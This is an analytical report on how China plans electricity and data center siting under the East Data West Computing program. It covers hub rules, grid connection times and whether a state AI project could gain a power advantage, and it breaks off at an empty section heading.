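# China's State-Directed Power Allocation and the East Data West Computing Program

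## How China governs electricity and computing, and the claim to be tested

East Data West Computing is a Chinese government program that steers new data centers toward eight regions, called hubs, and sends suitable computing work from the crowded east to the west, where land and energy are cheaper. Inside the hubs, planners have marked out ten clusters where companies are meant to build. *The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026), an opinion article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, traces the program to a May 2021 plan for a national system of computing hubs. The government launched the program nationwide in 2022.

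The program concerns where data centers are built, which matters largely because of electricity. A data center's computers run day and night, and a center built for artificial intelligence can draw as much power as a large industrial plant. American technology companies often wait years for a grid connection. In China, the state plans the power system and owns the main grids and most of the large generating companies. One claim is that Beijing could use this control to push a state AI project (a frontier AI effort that the government owns or directs) ahead of both private Chinese labs and foreign rivals, and that Western governments could not do the same. Testing this claim requires knowing who controls electricity and computing in China.

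### Who decides what

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning ministry, drafts the national economic plans. It also issues the main electricity market rules, sets the electricity prices that remain under government control and approves the largest power projects, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's China chapter in Chambers' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons* (2026). The National Energy Administration (NEA), which works under the NDRC, handles the day-to-day work: it approves or registers energy projects, licenses companies and supervises the industry.

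On paper, the NDRC oversees both the people who plan power and the people who plan computing. The March 2023 reorganization plan, translated in DigiChina's *Translation: Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023), moved responsibility for the layout and construction of digital infrastructure from the NDRC to a new National Data Administration, which the NDRC manages. The agency's head, Liu Liehong, promised at its first annual conference to speed up a nationwide computing network and to tie computing more closely to green electricity, as Cai reported in the South China Morning Post. Liu was still speaking about that network at a government summit in April 2026, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

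In practice, the NDRC shares responsibility for computing policy with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). MIIT led the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set computing targets for 2023 to 2025 and which five other bodies, including the central bank, also signed. The NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT jointly issued the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*. Both the NDRC and MIIT also responded to the overbuilding of data centers. Tom's Hardware reported that the NDRC tightened its reviews of data center projects and banned small computing facilities funded by local governments, while MIIT explored a national cloud platform to sell unused capacity.

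Three state-owned companies transmit China's electricity. State Grid runs the network in most of the country. China Southern Power Grid serves Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan, according to China Daily. Inner Mongolia Power runs the network in western Inner Mongolia. The two smaller companies matter more for computing than their size suggests, because Guangdong, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia all contain computing hubs. Private companies are allowed to operate only local distribution networks.

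Ownership of power generation is more mixed. The central government owns the biggest producers, including China Energy Investment, Huaneng, Datang, Huadian and Three Gorges. Provincial and city governments own others, such as Zhejiang Energy and Beijing Energy. Private companies such as Jinko Power and Tongwei also own plants. Foreign investors are allowed to own them too, but nuclear plants must stay under Chinese control.

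The system is least centralized at the provincial level. Dispatchers tell each power plant how much to produce, and the plants must adjust their output accordingly. The NEA is the national authority over dispatch, and provincial energy administrations are responsible for it within their own borders. But Trivium China's *State Council issues guidelines on accelerating national power system integration* (2026) explains that provinces have traditionally met most of their demand with their own heavily regulated coal power. This practice makes it harder to move electricity freely around the country. Local officials also court data center investors themselves, so Beijing's map is only one of the factors that determine where data centers are built.

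### Plan and market

Officials set prices in China's power sector for most of its history. A 2002 reform split the State Power Corporation into separate generating and grid companies, and a 2015 reform introduced competitive trading. Chambers reports that market transactions covered 64% of the country's electricity consumption by 2025. According to *China Sets 2030 Target for Unified National Power Market* (Zhang, 2026), February 2026 guidelines from the State Council, China's cabinet, aim to raise that share to about 70% by 2030 and to have every user outside guaranteed supply take part in the market directly by then. The full national market is due by 2035.

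"Market" needs some qualification here. Annual and monthly contracts lock in most of the volume, and spot markets, which set prices a day ahead or closer to delivery, balance the rest. Households and farms still pay tariffs that the government sets. Everyone who uses the grid in effect pays a government-set price too, since the NDRC regulates what grid companies may charge. Since 2024, coal plants have also received a separate payment for being available. A typical trade may well involve a state-owned generator and a state-owned grid. The guidelines also call for aligning the market more closely with power planning, as Xinhua's *China to improve cross-regional power allocation* (2026) notes, so the planners do not intend to withdraw.

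A large data center is a customer in this system. Users connected at 10 kilovolts or above must generally buy electricity on the market, either directly or through a licensed retailer. The newer alternative is green power direct connection, a dedicated line from a wind or solar plant to the user. The NDRC and the NEA issued rules for these connections in May 2025 for single users and a year later for groups of users.

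Private firms are therefore mostly users of the power system. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance build AI models and run computing facilities, but they do not control the grid that supplies their electricity, and many have never needed to think about it. Liao Yu of the China-Germany Innovation Alliance, quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026), compared the grid to a good nanny whose cooking lets the family's own skills go rusty. Liao said that Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each employ 200 to 300 people on energy, while a Chinese computing company may have no energy specialist.

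The Chinese government uses the term compute-power coordination (算电协同) for planning and running data centers and the power system together. This coordination has to reconcile the differing interests of grid companies, computing operators and the operators' customers, as China Policy's *the AI+ energy action plan* points out. A grid company does not want to build a substation for demand that never comes. An operator wants cheap power that never fails, and the customer may care mainly about a quick reply.

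### Units and terms

Two units recur in any discussion of this subject, and writers often confuse them. A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which electricity flows at one moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount delivered over time: one gigawatt running for a thousand hours makes one terawatt-hour. The NEA put the consumption of China's computing centers in 2025 at 170 TWh. A year has 8,760 hours, so

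170 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.019 TW, or about 19 GW.

That is the average load, the power the centers would have drawn if they had used electricity at a constant rate all year. Peak load is higher, and the grid must be able to meet it.

Nameplate capacity is the most a power plant can produce at one moment. At the end of 2025 China had about 3,890 GW of it, 47% in wind and solar, according to Enerdata. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that the country generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours that year. That works out to an average of roughly 1,200 GW, a little under a third of nameplate capacity. Not all of the difference is spare capacity that new customers could use, because solar panels produce nothing at night, wind output varies, and some coal plants are held in reserve.

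Firm capacity is the part of a plant's rated capacity that grid operators can rely on when demand peaks. They can rely on most of a coal plant's rated capacity if it has fuel on site, but on almost none of a solar farm's on a winter evening. A data center that runs around the clock needs firm supply, or storage and a grid connection to cover gaps in variable supply.

The reverse problem is curtailment, when a wind or solar plant produces less than it could because the grid cannot take the output. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* reports that about a third of Tibet's potential solar output was curtailed in the first half of 2025. Computing could use this power, seemingly for free, but only at certain hours and usually far from large cities.

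Whether a data center can use such power depends on the kind of computing it does. Training builds an AI model by running huge numbers of calculations over weeks or months. It can run far from users, and some of it can be delayed. At a computing base in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, the operator Zhongjin Data shifts training toward midday, when solar output is highest. A drawback is that training's power demand swings sharply, because thousands of chips start and pause together. Inference runs the finished model for users and often has to return answers quickly, so much of it stays near the eastern cities.

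### The claim in five premises

The argument for a power-driven Chinese state AI project rests on five premises:

1. The Chinese state can direct power and land to the sites it chooses.
2. It has electricity to spare.
3. Power and suitable sites limit AI more than chips do.
4. The state would give the advantage to its own AI project.
5. Western states could not match this for a project of theirs.

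The premises support two separate conclusions, that a state project would have an advantage over foreign rivals and that it would have one over private Chinese labs. The first depends on the West being unable to respond, and the second on the state favoring its own project. The premises partly conflict on the second. If electricity is plentiful for everyone, Alibaba can have what it needs, and a state project gains little from priority access to power. To gain an advantage over private labs, it would need preferential access to something scarce, such as grid connections, the best sites or chips.

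Chinese state media often say that Beijing can direct power where it wants. Pochelyntsev describes "centralized coordination of computing and energy infrastructure" as China's main approach. Li and Chi (2026) go further in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state-run Global Times, arguing that China's unified grid can move and balance power nationally, which American firms on a fragmented grid cannot do. They call electricity Washington's "shortest stave", a reference to the barrel that holds only as much as its shortest plank allows.

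David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese electricity, is the person most quoted on the country's spare supply. He told Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, that China's reserve margin, the capacity it holds beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80% to 100% nationwide, compared with about 15% on American regional grids. He said Chinese planners see AI data centers as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply" and could turn to idle coal plants if renewables fell behind. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, reported after touring the country's AI hubs that people there treated energy as a "solved problem".

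Elon Musk has argued plainly that power matters more than chips. At Davos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he called electrical power the limiting factor for deploying AI and predicted that the industry would very soon, perhaps within the year, make more chips than it could turn on. He added that China did not have this problem. In a podcast that month, he said that on current trends China "will far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute", as quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute'* (2026). That forecast also depended on his expectation that China would "figure out the chips". Six months later, in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he acknowledged that China was still short of advanced chips and expected it to solve this by building its own lithography machines, which print circuits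 onto silicon.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race." He cited government energy subsidies in China and the prospect of 50 separate sets of state rules in America. "Power is free," he said of China in the same interview, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported that Huang softened the prediction within hours, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America".

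A month later Huang gave a fuller account at CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). Huang divided AI into five layers. He said China led in energy, with twice America's supply, and in the speed of building infrastructure. He estimated that an American AI data center takes about three years from groundbreaking. He put the United States "generations ahead" on chips and perhaps six months ahead on the best models. In applications, the top layer, he worried that a more optimistic Chinese public would adopt AI faster. A fair citation of Huang for the claim therefore includes the American lead in chips as well as the Chinese lead in energy. Huang also had a commercial interest, since American and Chinese restrictions were keeping Nvidia's best products out of China.

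OpenAI gave the power argument its slogan, the "electron gap". The phrase appeared in the company's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) and again a month later, in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office from its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025). The letter used it for the difference between the 429 GW of capacity that China added in 2024 and the 51 GW that the United States added. Both figures are nameplate capacity. The letter also described American energy construction as caught in a "regulatory chokehold", citing as one example a Midwest transmission line that took 13 years to complete.

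In the letter, Lehane asks for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, faster permits and wider tax credits. These requests make sense only if Washington could close the gap, and Lehane did not argue that the West is incapable of catching up. Fishman is more pessimistic, saying that American investors want their money back in three to five years, while power projects can take a decade to build and pay off. In Fishman's view, the American system is not set up to build the grid it needs without public financing to carry that risk.

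The remaining premise, that Beijing would reserve the advantage for an AI project of its own, has no such advocate. Musk told The Economist there was a "good chance" that Chinese AI firms would lead at some point, and was impressed by a model from Moonshot AI, a private lab. The CSIS discussion of the resources Beijing puts behind a national champion was about Huawei, which makes chips and telecommunications equipment. OpenAI's letter is about national capacity and does not name a Chinese lab.

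## How the East Data West Computing program decides where data centers go

China's planners influence where data centers go through a list of preferred locations and an energy review that every large project must pass before construction. They have tightened the list's rules several times since 2021. But companies still decide whether to build, and provincial and city officials carry out most of the reviews.

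### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In 2023, about 80% of the data centers in use were still in or near the crowded, wealthy areas where demand was strongest, according to Huanqiu's *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). The NDRC, MIIT, the NEA and the central cyberspace office had set out to change this in May 2021 with a plan for computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*.

The plan named eight hubs. The first four, Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing, have many users. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, have renewable energy and a suitable climate. The ministries allowed up to two clusters in each of the first four hubs and one in each of the others, and reserved the right to add hubs later.

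In February 2022, Chinese authorities approved construction in all eight hubs and laid out ten clusters. China Telecom's cloud business (2022) called the program the country's fourth "super project", after the schemes that carry water, gas and electricity across China. There were still eight hubs and ten clusters in August 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). That October, the state broadcaster's *视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (CCTV News, 2026) described every cluster except the tenth, a demonstration zone where Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang meet.

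| Hub | Clusters | Local features |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serves Beijing with a one-way delay under 2 milliseconds |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demonstration zone; Wuhu | Wuhu sells computing as a catalog of products |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Processes data from Hong Kong and Macao and sends it back |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Chongqing sends some model training to Xinjiang, 2,000 km away |
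| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | More than 85% green power |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Hydropower, mild weather and naturally cool caves |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Trains large models, mainly on Chinese chips |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Desert air for cooling; average temperature 8.8°C |

The ministries' hub list partly confirmed what the state-owned carrier China Telecom was already doing. The company had been building its Guizhou campus since 2013. By 2020 it had assigned Inner Mongolia and Guizhou to backup and offline analysis, and the four big demand regions to services that need quick responses. The ministries adopted much the same division a year later.

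### Which work was meant to go west

The 2021 plan sorts computing by how much delay it can tolerate. Data centers inside cities handle work such as high-frequency trading, connected vehicles and virtual reality, with a one-way delay of no more than 10 milliseconds in principle. Clusters have a limit of 20 milliseconds and handle jobs such as video calls, remote medicine and AI inference. The four western clusters were to give priority to back-office processing, offline analysis and storage backup, which can wait.

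Distance uses up less of this allowance than one might expect. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a 2,000 km route takes

2,000 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 10 milliseconds one way.

Indirect routes and network equipment add to the delay between hubs, but Huanqiu reported that one-way delay had fallen below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2022. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a China Mobile network in Hubei province that links Wuhan to all eight hubs with a delay of 10 milliseconds.

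Officials have since changed their minds about inference. In *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), an interview republished by the Evenki Autonomous Banner government, the National Data Administration listed training, inference, video rendering and backup as work that could move west. It gave self-driving cars and securities trading as examples of work to keep nearby. The change makes sense for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, since its user will hardly notice another 20 milliseconds. On latency alone, much inference could leave the eastern cities.

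### The siting rules

Until late 2023, the program relied mostly on encouragement. Provinces worked under central limits on energy use, and the 2021 plan offered qualifying projects inside the clusters help with energy quotas. In December 2023, five authorities issued an implementation opinion that called for the program's layout to become a "rigid constraint". The green data center plan (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*), issued by the NDRC and its partner agencies in July 2024, added conditions for individual projects.

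The most important condition, set out in the July 2024 plan, is that developers should give priority to the hub clusters when they build large or very large data centers. Chinese officials generally call a data center large if it has at least 3,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, and very large if it has at least 10,000. The threshold for a large center is therefore about 7.5 megawatts (MW), well below the size of a serious AI training center. Wang (2025) reported in *新能源高质量消纳“施工图”出炉* that NDRC spokesperson Li Chao used firmer language in November 2025, saying that new facilities of this size must "in principle" go in the clusters.

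In Chinese official language, "in principle" leaves room for exceptions, so this is a strong presumption, not a ban. The NDRC, MIIT, the NEA and the National Data Administration share national responsibility for it. The main checkpoint is the energy-saving review, which provincial or local energy-saving authorities normally conduct. A company that fails the review may not start building.

The ministries also wanted the hubs to receive at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, as Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported when the opinion came out. The same four bodies are responsible for this target. It guides planners but does not directly bind companies, because no reviewer can reject a project for missing a national percentage.

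The hubs very probably met the target. Wang and Wu report that the hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, and most of that capacity dates from after 2022. The comparison is inexact because the target covered new computing of every kind, not only AI. It is also hard to tell from this share how much computing moved west. Each hub is a whole region under the 2021 plan, and if officials count that way, a new center in Shanghai helps meet the target as much as one in Zhongwei.

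Another rule is meant to stop cities from building more data centers when they cannot fill the ones they have. Officials should in principle plan no new cluster or large data center in a city where rack occupancy is below 50% in data centers that have been open for more than a year. The Beijing municipal government's *名词解释*, an official glossary, defines rack occupancy as racks actually in use divided by total racks.

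The text makes no exception for western clusters. One weakness is that a rack full of idle servers can count as occupied. City and provincial officials must apply the rule at the planning stage, often to projects they tried to attract themselves, while the four national bodies supervise. It is hard to establish whether China met the accompanying goal of 60% national occupancy by the end of 2025. The 2026 accounts of the program's progress by Wang and Wu and by Science and Technology Daily give no occupancy figure.

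The efficiency limits are easier to check because reviewers can apply them to each design. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overhead add 20% to the equipment's electricity use. The July 2024 plan set a limit of 1.25 for new and expanded large centers by the end of 2025, and 1.2 for projects in the hubs. The NDRC leads on this rule. The 1.2 limit is demanding but achievable. China Telecom reported a best value of 1.18 at its Guizhou campus in 2020.

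For existing centers, the goal was to bring the national average power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.5 by the end of 2025. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) reports that the average had already fallen to 1.48 by the end of 2023, when a three-year action plan ended, from 1.54 a year earlier. Planners were therefore asking the industry as a whole only to maintain its average, while asking much more of new projects.

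New data centers in the hubs were to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. Officials examine the developer's renewable energy plan as part of the energy-saving review, so they can demand changes before construction. Developers can meet the target partly by trading green power or certificates, so a center can comply and still draw coal power on a windless night. The July 2024 plan also encouraged trials of direct supply, which the government has since regulated. Horinger's 85% exceeds the target, but it covers only one cluster, not new centers across all eight hubs. Ye notes that trading green power between provinces remains difficult because output varies and long-distance transmission is expensive. This gives developers another reason to build near wind and solar farms.

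The July 2024 plan gives Beijing a written basis for moving chosen AI projects through the approvals faster. Under the plan, local governments should speed up energy-saving reviews, strengthen the green power supply and guarantee energy for computing centers that belong to the national layout for "major AI productive forces" and fit industrial and siting policy. This treatment is not reserved for state-owned projects, so a private company's data center could qualify if planners included it in the national layout.

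### The 2026-2030 Five-Year Plan

The current Five-Year Plan continues the program, but its computing passages set no new quota for where data centers go. In Euclera's English translation, the infrastructure chapter calls for "a multi-level computing infrastructure system and a nationwide integrated computing network". An accompanying box describes a planned platform to monitor and schedule computing, with common standards for connecting data centers to it. The box sets a target of 500,000 advanced 5G base stations but gives no figure for racks or petaflops.

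A separate chapter on computing calls for faster construction of the hub clusters and for a study of whether to build "ultra-large" AI computing clusters. But it also supports moderate growth outside the hubs where users need low latency. Companies are to build and run computing facilities on market terms, and the government can buy or rent what it needs. The planners therefore expect to guide an industry that mostly finances itself.

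Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, attributes the emphasis on pooling to American export controls. Because advanced chips are hard to obtain, the government wants to get more work from the hardware already in the country. According to Wang and Wu, the monitoring platform was tracking 1.37 million petaflops of AI computing by mid-2026, about 72% of the national total. The platform shows planners where capacity is and how busy it is, but this does not by itself let them assign work to a private company's servers.

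The government now lists the computing network among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity, according to Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026). In June 2026 the NEA included computing power in a national energy plan for the first time. Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan* reports that the plan projects computing's electricity demand will grow by more than 100 TWh a year through 2030.

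### One project in two places

A private company might want to train AI models in a new data center with 50 MW of computing equipment. At 2.5 kilowatts per standard rack, that equals 20,000 racks, enough for the center to count as very large under official standards.

Suppose the company chooses Horinger. The location already satisfies the siting rule. It registers the project, arranges land with the local authorities and has to hope that rack occupancy in the surrounding city is at least 50%. It then submits its design for the energy-saving review. With a PUE of 1.2, the center would draw

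50 MW × 1.2 = 60 MW.

A design that needed 65 MW in total to run 50 MW of computing equipment would have a PUE of 1.3 and should fail. Reviewers also look at the servers' efficiency, the water supply and the plan for using more than 80% green power. If the province is short of energy quota, officials can cite the 2021 promise to help projects in the clusters. The company still needs a grid connection. After the center opens, inspectors can check whether it performs as promised.

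The company might instead prefer Qingdao, an eastern port city in Shandong province that is outside all the hubs. The 2021 plan calls for such places to have moderate-sized data centers that serve local needs. A 50 MW training center does not fit this description, and the NDRC has held since November 2025 that it belongs in a cluster. The company could ask for an exception, but latency is a poor argument for a training center. It could also shrink the center to less than 7.5 MW, about a seventh of what it wanted.

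Even if Qingdao's officials supported the full project, the occupancy rule would still apply. The PUE limit would be slightly looser, at 1.25, which would allow a total draw of 62.5 MW. Provincial reviewers might also ask the city to offset the new energy use by closing inefficient data centers, which the July 2024 plan encourages. The company would probably find it easier to build in Horinger or rent computing from an operator already there.

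Shanghai is an example of an eastern city that does its own screening. It belongs to the Yangtze River Delta hub, although most of the city lies outside the cluster. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) judged that existing data centers basically met the city's needs and said it would coordinate their scale, location and energy use. The next year, outside experts assessed proposed projects against the city's construction guidelines, and the commission (2023) published a list of those that passed. Four of the listed projects, in Pudong and Minhang, have exactly 3,000 racks and 18 MW each, which suggests that developers tailored their proposals to the rules.

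Shanghai accepted these projects in 2023 even though they reached the official size for a large center and national policy favored putting such centers in clusters. Guidelines from the Shanghai commission (2025) now require an applicant for an AI computing center to justify its site, size, purpose, technology, energy use and intended customers. The city's 2026 inspection program, announced by the Shanghai commission (2026), covers the energy use of computing facilities with more than 800 racks.

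### What has grown since 2022

China had more than 6.5 million standard racks in use at the end of 2022, according to *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. The academy's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024) put the number at 8.1 million a year later and the racks' electricity use in 2023 at 150 TWh. By June 2026 the number had reached 15.56 million, about 2.4 times the 2022 figure, according to Hualong's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二！一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026).

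Qingyang has grown fastest among the hubs' clusters, although it started last. Hualong reports that it had more than 110,000 racks and 306,000 petaflops in October 2026, nearly all for AI. CCTV.com's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026) reported in November that another center with more than 12,000 racks was about to open in Qingyang and that 26 centers were under large-scale construction in Horinger. In Zhongwei, builders were working through the winter to keep up with orders.

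Qingyang has only 0.7% of China's racks. If 1.37 million petaflops is 72% of national AI capacity, the total in mid-2026 was about 1.9 million petaflops, and Qingyang's October figure equals roughly 16% of that. A rack count understates the importance of a cluster like Qingyang because AI servers pack far more computing into a rack than ordinary servers do.

The petaflop totals are also hard to compare. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. For 2022, the academy put China's capacity at 180 exaflops counting operating facilities and 302 counting equipment shipped over six years. MIIT's figure was 197, according to the South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. The 2022 figures cover ordinary computing as well as AI, so comparing them with the 1.9 million petaflops of AI capacity in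 2026 would distort the growth.

Computing capacity also depends on precision, because computers can perform more calculations per second when they store each number with fewer digits. *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, Shenzhen's computing plan, therefore sets separate targets for 2025: 14 exaflops of general computing at 32-bit precision, 25 of AI computing at 16-bit and 2 of supercomputing at 64-bit. The sum of these targets would have no clear meaning.

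A rough check on Qingyang shows why official petaflop totals can't be used to work out how many advanced chips a cluster has or how well they train a large model. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 110,000 standard racks provide 275 MW, or about 0.9 kilowatts per petaflop. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 1.3 kilowatts per petaflop at 16-bit precision. A cluster built mainly on Chinese chips is unlikely to be that much more efficient. Qingyang's racks probably draw more than the standard amount of power, or officials count its petaflops at a lower precision.

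Data center capacity has also grown outside the preferred sites. Shenzhen planned for 500,000 racks within the city by 2025, although its hub's cluster is in Shaoguan. An undersea data center off Shanghai's coast, powered directly by offshore wind, recently entered full commercial operation, and CCTV.com reports that leading AI companies use it for inference.

Chongqing, which Beijing chose as a computing center, is looking for capacity in Xinjiang, a region with abundant wind and solar power that is not on the hub list. The municipal government's June 2026 plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), supports companies that help build a computing base there, including clusters of 10,000 or more chips. The city wants access to 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027.

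## How planners and State Grid deliver power to a chosen hub

Even at a designated hub, before a data center that draws tens or hundreds of megawatts can open, planners have to forecast its demand and include the necessary equipment in a grid plan, and a grid company has to build the substation and the line. State bodies and state-owned companies do nearly all of this work, so it is the most direct test of whether Beijing can send power where it chooses. The result depends largely on how long the work takes.

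### From forecast to dispatch

Forecasts of computing demand change quickly. The NEA expects computing to use 800 TWh in 2030, which would require consumption to grow by about 36% a year from its 2025 level. China Policy points out that 800 TWh is twice the middle scenario MIIT's research academy had modeled a year earlier. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports an industry forecast of 774 TWh.

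A grid company cannot use a national total to decide how large a substation to build in one district, and it has good reason to distrust developers' numbers. Yue Hao, a senior engineer at State Grid Jibei, the subsidiary that serves northern Hebei, says that data centers in the northwest reach only 30% of their planned electrical load by their fifth year. If a grid company built 300 MW of capacity because a campus asked for it, the campus would draw only 90 MW by then, leaving 210 MW unused.

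The next step is the national power system plan for 2026-2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*. Under this plan, the NDRC and the NEA coordinate the major decisions, provincial energy authorities carry out the plan in their territory, and power companies are responsible for construction and safety. It also requires officials to plan computing and power projects together, so a grid company that knows where a cluster will grow can start on a substation before any particular data center applies for a connection.

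A substation's transformers lower the transmission network's voltage to a level the data center can use. Operators of large data centers usually want two separate supplies, so that a fault on one does not stop the servers. The data center company applies to the grid company for a connection, and the grid company replies with a supply plan that names the connection point. Inner Mongolia's September 2026 rules on direct connections describe the supporting works between that point and the user's equipment as built and paid for by the grid company. This arrangement spares the data center company a large initial bill, but the company has to wait for the grid company's construction schedule.

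A data center's supply contract is separate from its grid connection. The center can buy a year's electricity on the market in an afternoon, but it cannot draw more power if the transformer serving it is already at full capacity. Once the center is running, dispatchers continuously balance generation against demand. The contract determines who pays whom, but a center that buys from a wind farm 500 km away through the public grid still draws the same mix of electricity as its neighbors.

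### Moving electricity or moving computing

To carry power from the west and north to the eastern cities, grid companies use ultra-high-voltage lines, which in China means alternating current at 1,000 kilovolts (kV) or direct current at 800 kV and above. The reason for the high voltage is heat. The power a line carries is its voltage times its current, while the power it loses as heat rises with the square of the current. A direct-current line at plus and minus 800 kV has 1,600 kV between its two conductors, so to carry 8 GW it needs

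8,000,000 kW ÷ 1,600 kV = 5,000 amperes.

At half the voltage the line would need 10,000 amperes, and the same conductors would lose four times as much power.

Under the 2026-2030 plan, planners aim to raise west-to-east transmission capacity from 340 GW in 2025 to more than 420 GW in 2030. An 80 GW increase equals the capacity of ten 8 GW lines, though planners expect some of it to come from upgrading existing lines. They also want to increase the amount of power provinces can send to support each other from 80 GW to 120 GW, partly by building converter stations that link neighboring grids, such as between Shaanxi and Chongqing and between Sichuan and Guizhou.

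The plan keeps China's regional grids as separate, unsynchronized systems, joined by direct-current links through these converter stations. This limits how far they can operate as the single, nationally balanced grid that the Global Times describes. Dispatchers can move a great deal of power over the links, but only up to each link's capacity, and every receiving province wants its share.

Data centers offer a way around this because data travels through optical fiber at very little cost. A company can put the servers beside the wind farm and send back the results. The NDRC's July 2024 green data center plan already called for matching large wind and solar bases with the hubs. Under the NEA's forecast, computing will draw about 91 GW on average in 2030. If a quarter of that load were in the west instead of the east, about 23 GW would not have to cross the country, which is roughly the capacity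 of three ultra-high-voltage lines.

Companies can also benefit financially. Wang Chaoyang, who manages Alibaba Cloud's data centers worldwide, estimates that putting a 1 GW center in a low-price region instead of a developed coastal one can save about 5 billion yuan a year, according to China Policy. A center of this size running at full load all year uses 8.76 TWh, so the estimate implies a price gap of about 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour. That gap is wide, and the estimated saving is probably near the most a company could expect.

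Moving computing west can replace only part of the transmission that the east needs, because a data center in Ningxia relieves the eastern grid only of computing load, while a new line can also supply factories, trains and air conditioners. Demand in the east is also still growing quickly. *打造绿色智算中心 探索算电协同新路* (徐 and 王, 2026) reported that electricity use by computing in Zhejiang province rose by more than 50% in a year and approaches 15% of the load in parts of Yuhang, the Hangzhou district where Alibaba Cloud has large facilities.

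### How long a connection takes

Experts on the Chinese grid disagree sharply about connection times. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article, quotes David Fishman calling grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centers. Wang Zesen, deputy director of a power system institute at State Grid Jibei, says a computing center takes about eight months to complete, while the substation that supports it takes three to five years. Wang told Yicai Global that the longer estimate applies to substations at 220 kV or above and holds "even in the fastest case".

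If the company and the grid company started work on the same day, the finished data center would wait 28 to 52 months for its substation. That wait is hard to call a non-issue, but the two men are probably describing different projects.

Much of the difference comes from project size, which largely determines the voltage. As a rough engineering guide, Chinese grid companies connect users of up to about 10 MW at 10 kV, users of several tens of megawatts at 35 to 110 kV, and users above about 100 MW at 220 kV. A center drawing 60 MW could connect at 110 kV, perhaps to an existing substation with spare capacity. A campus of 240 MW would need 220 kV and might well need its own substation. Smaller projects can also face delays, because 110 kV substations draw their power from larger ones, which may have no spare capacity.

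Data centers account for more than 10% of electricity consumption in State Grid Jibei's area, compared with less than 2% nationwide. One AI cluster there, in Huailai county near Beijing, has more than 200,000 servers and draws over 1 GW, according to GMT8 Press' *Calculate together to meet the great opportunity* (2026), which relays a report by the state broadcaster. Only the cluster's first phase is complete. Wang works in one of the places where computing puts the most pressure on the grid, while Fishman was comparing China as a whole with the United States.

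In Shaoguan, the cluster in Guangdong, Guangdong Grid avoided much of the wait by building substations at the same time as the computing parks (王, 许 and 刘, 2026). By June 2026 the company, a subsidiary of China Southern Power Grid, had spent more than 650 million yuan on three main substations, which support 22 computing projects. The projects are planned to have 120,000 standard racks in total, or about 300 MW at 2.5 kW per rack. Many of the sites draw power from two substations over physically separate lines. The article is a flattering account of the company's own work and doesn't give a connection time for any one project, but it does show that planners can get the slow work of building substations done in advance.

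Both statements can therefore be true. Fishman's is reasonable for a medium-sized center in a district where the grid company has spare capacity, and Wang's for a campus of several hundred megawatts in a district where it has none. Neither man says how many connections have been completed, so their remarks don't show how common each case is. A frontier training campus would very likely need a connection of 220 kV or more. Beijing could give a state AI project a site that already has a substation, or put a new substation at the front of the provincial grid plan. If it picked an unprepared site, even a project with the highest political backing could wait for years.

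### The May 2026 action plan

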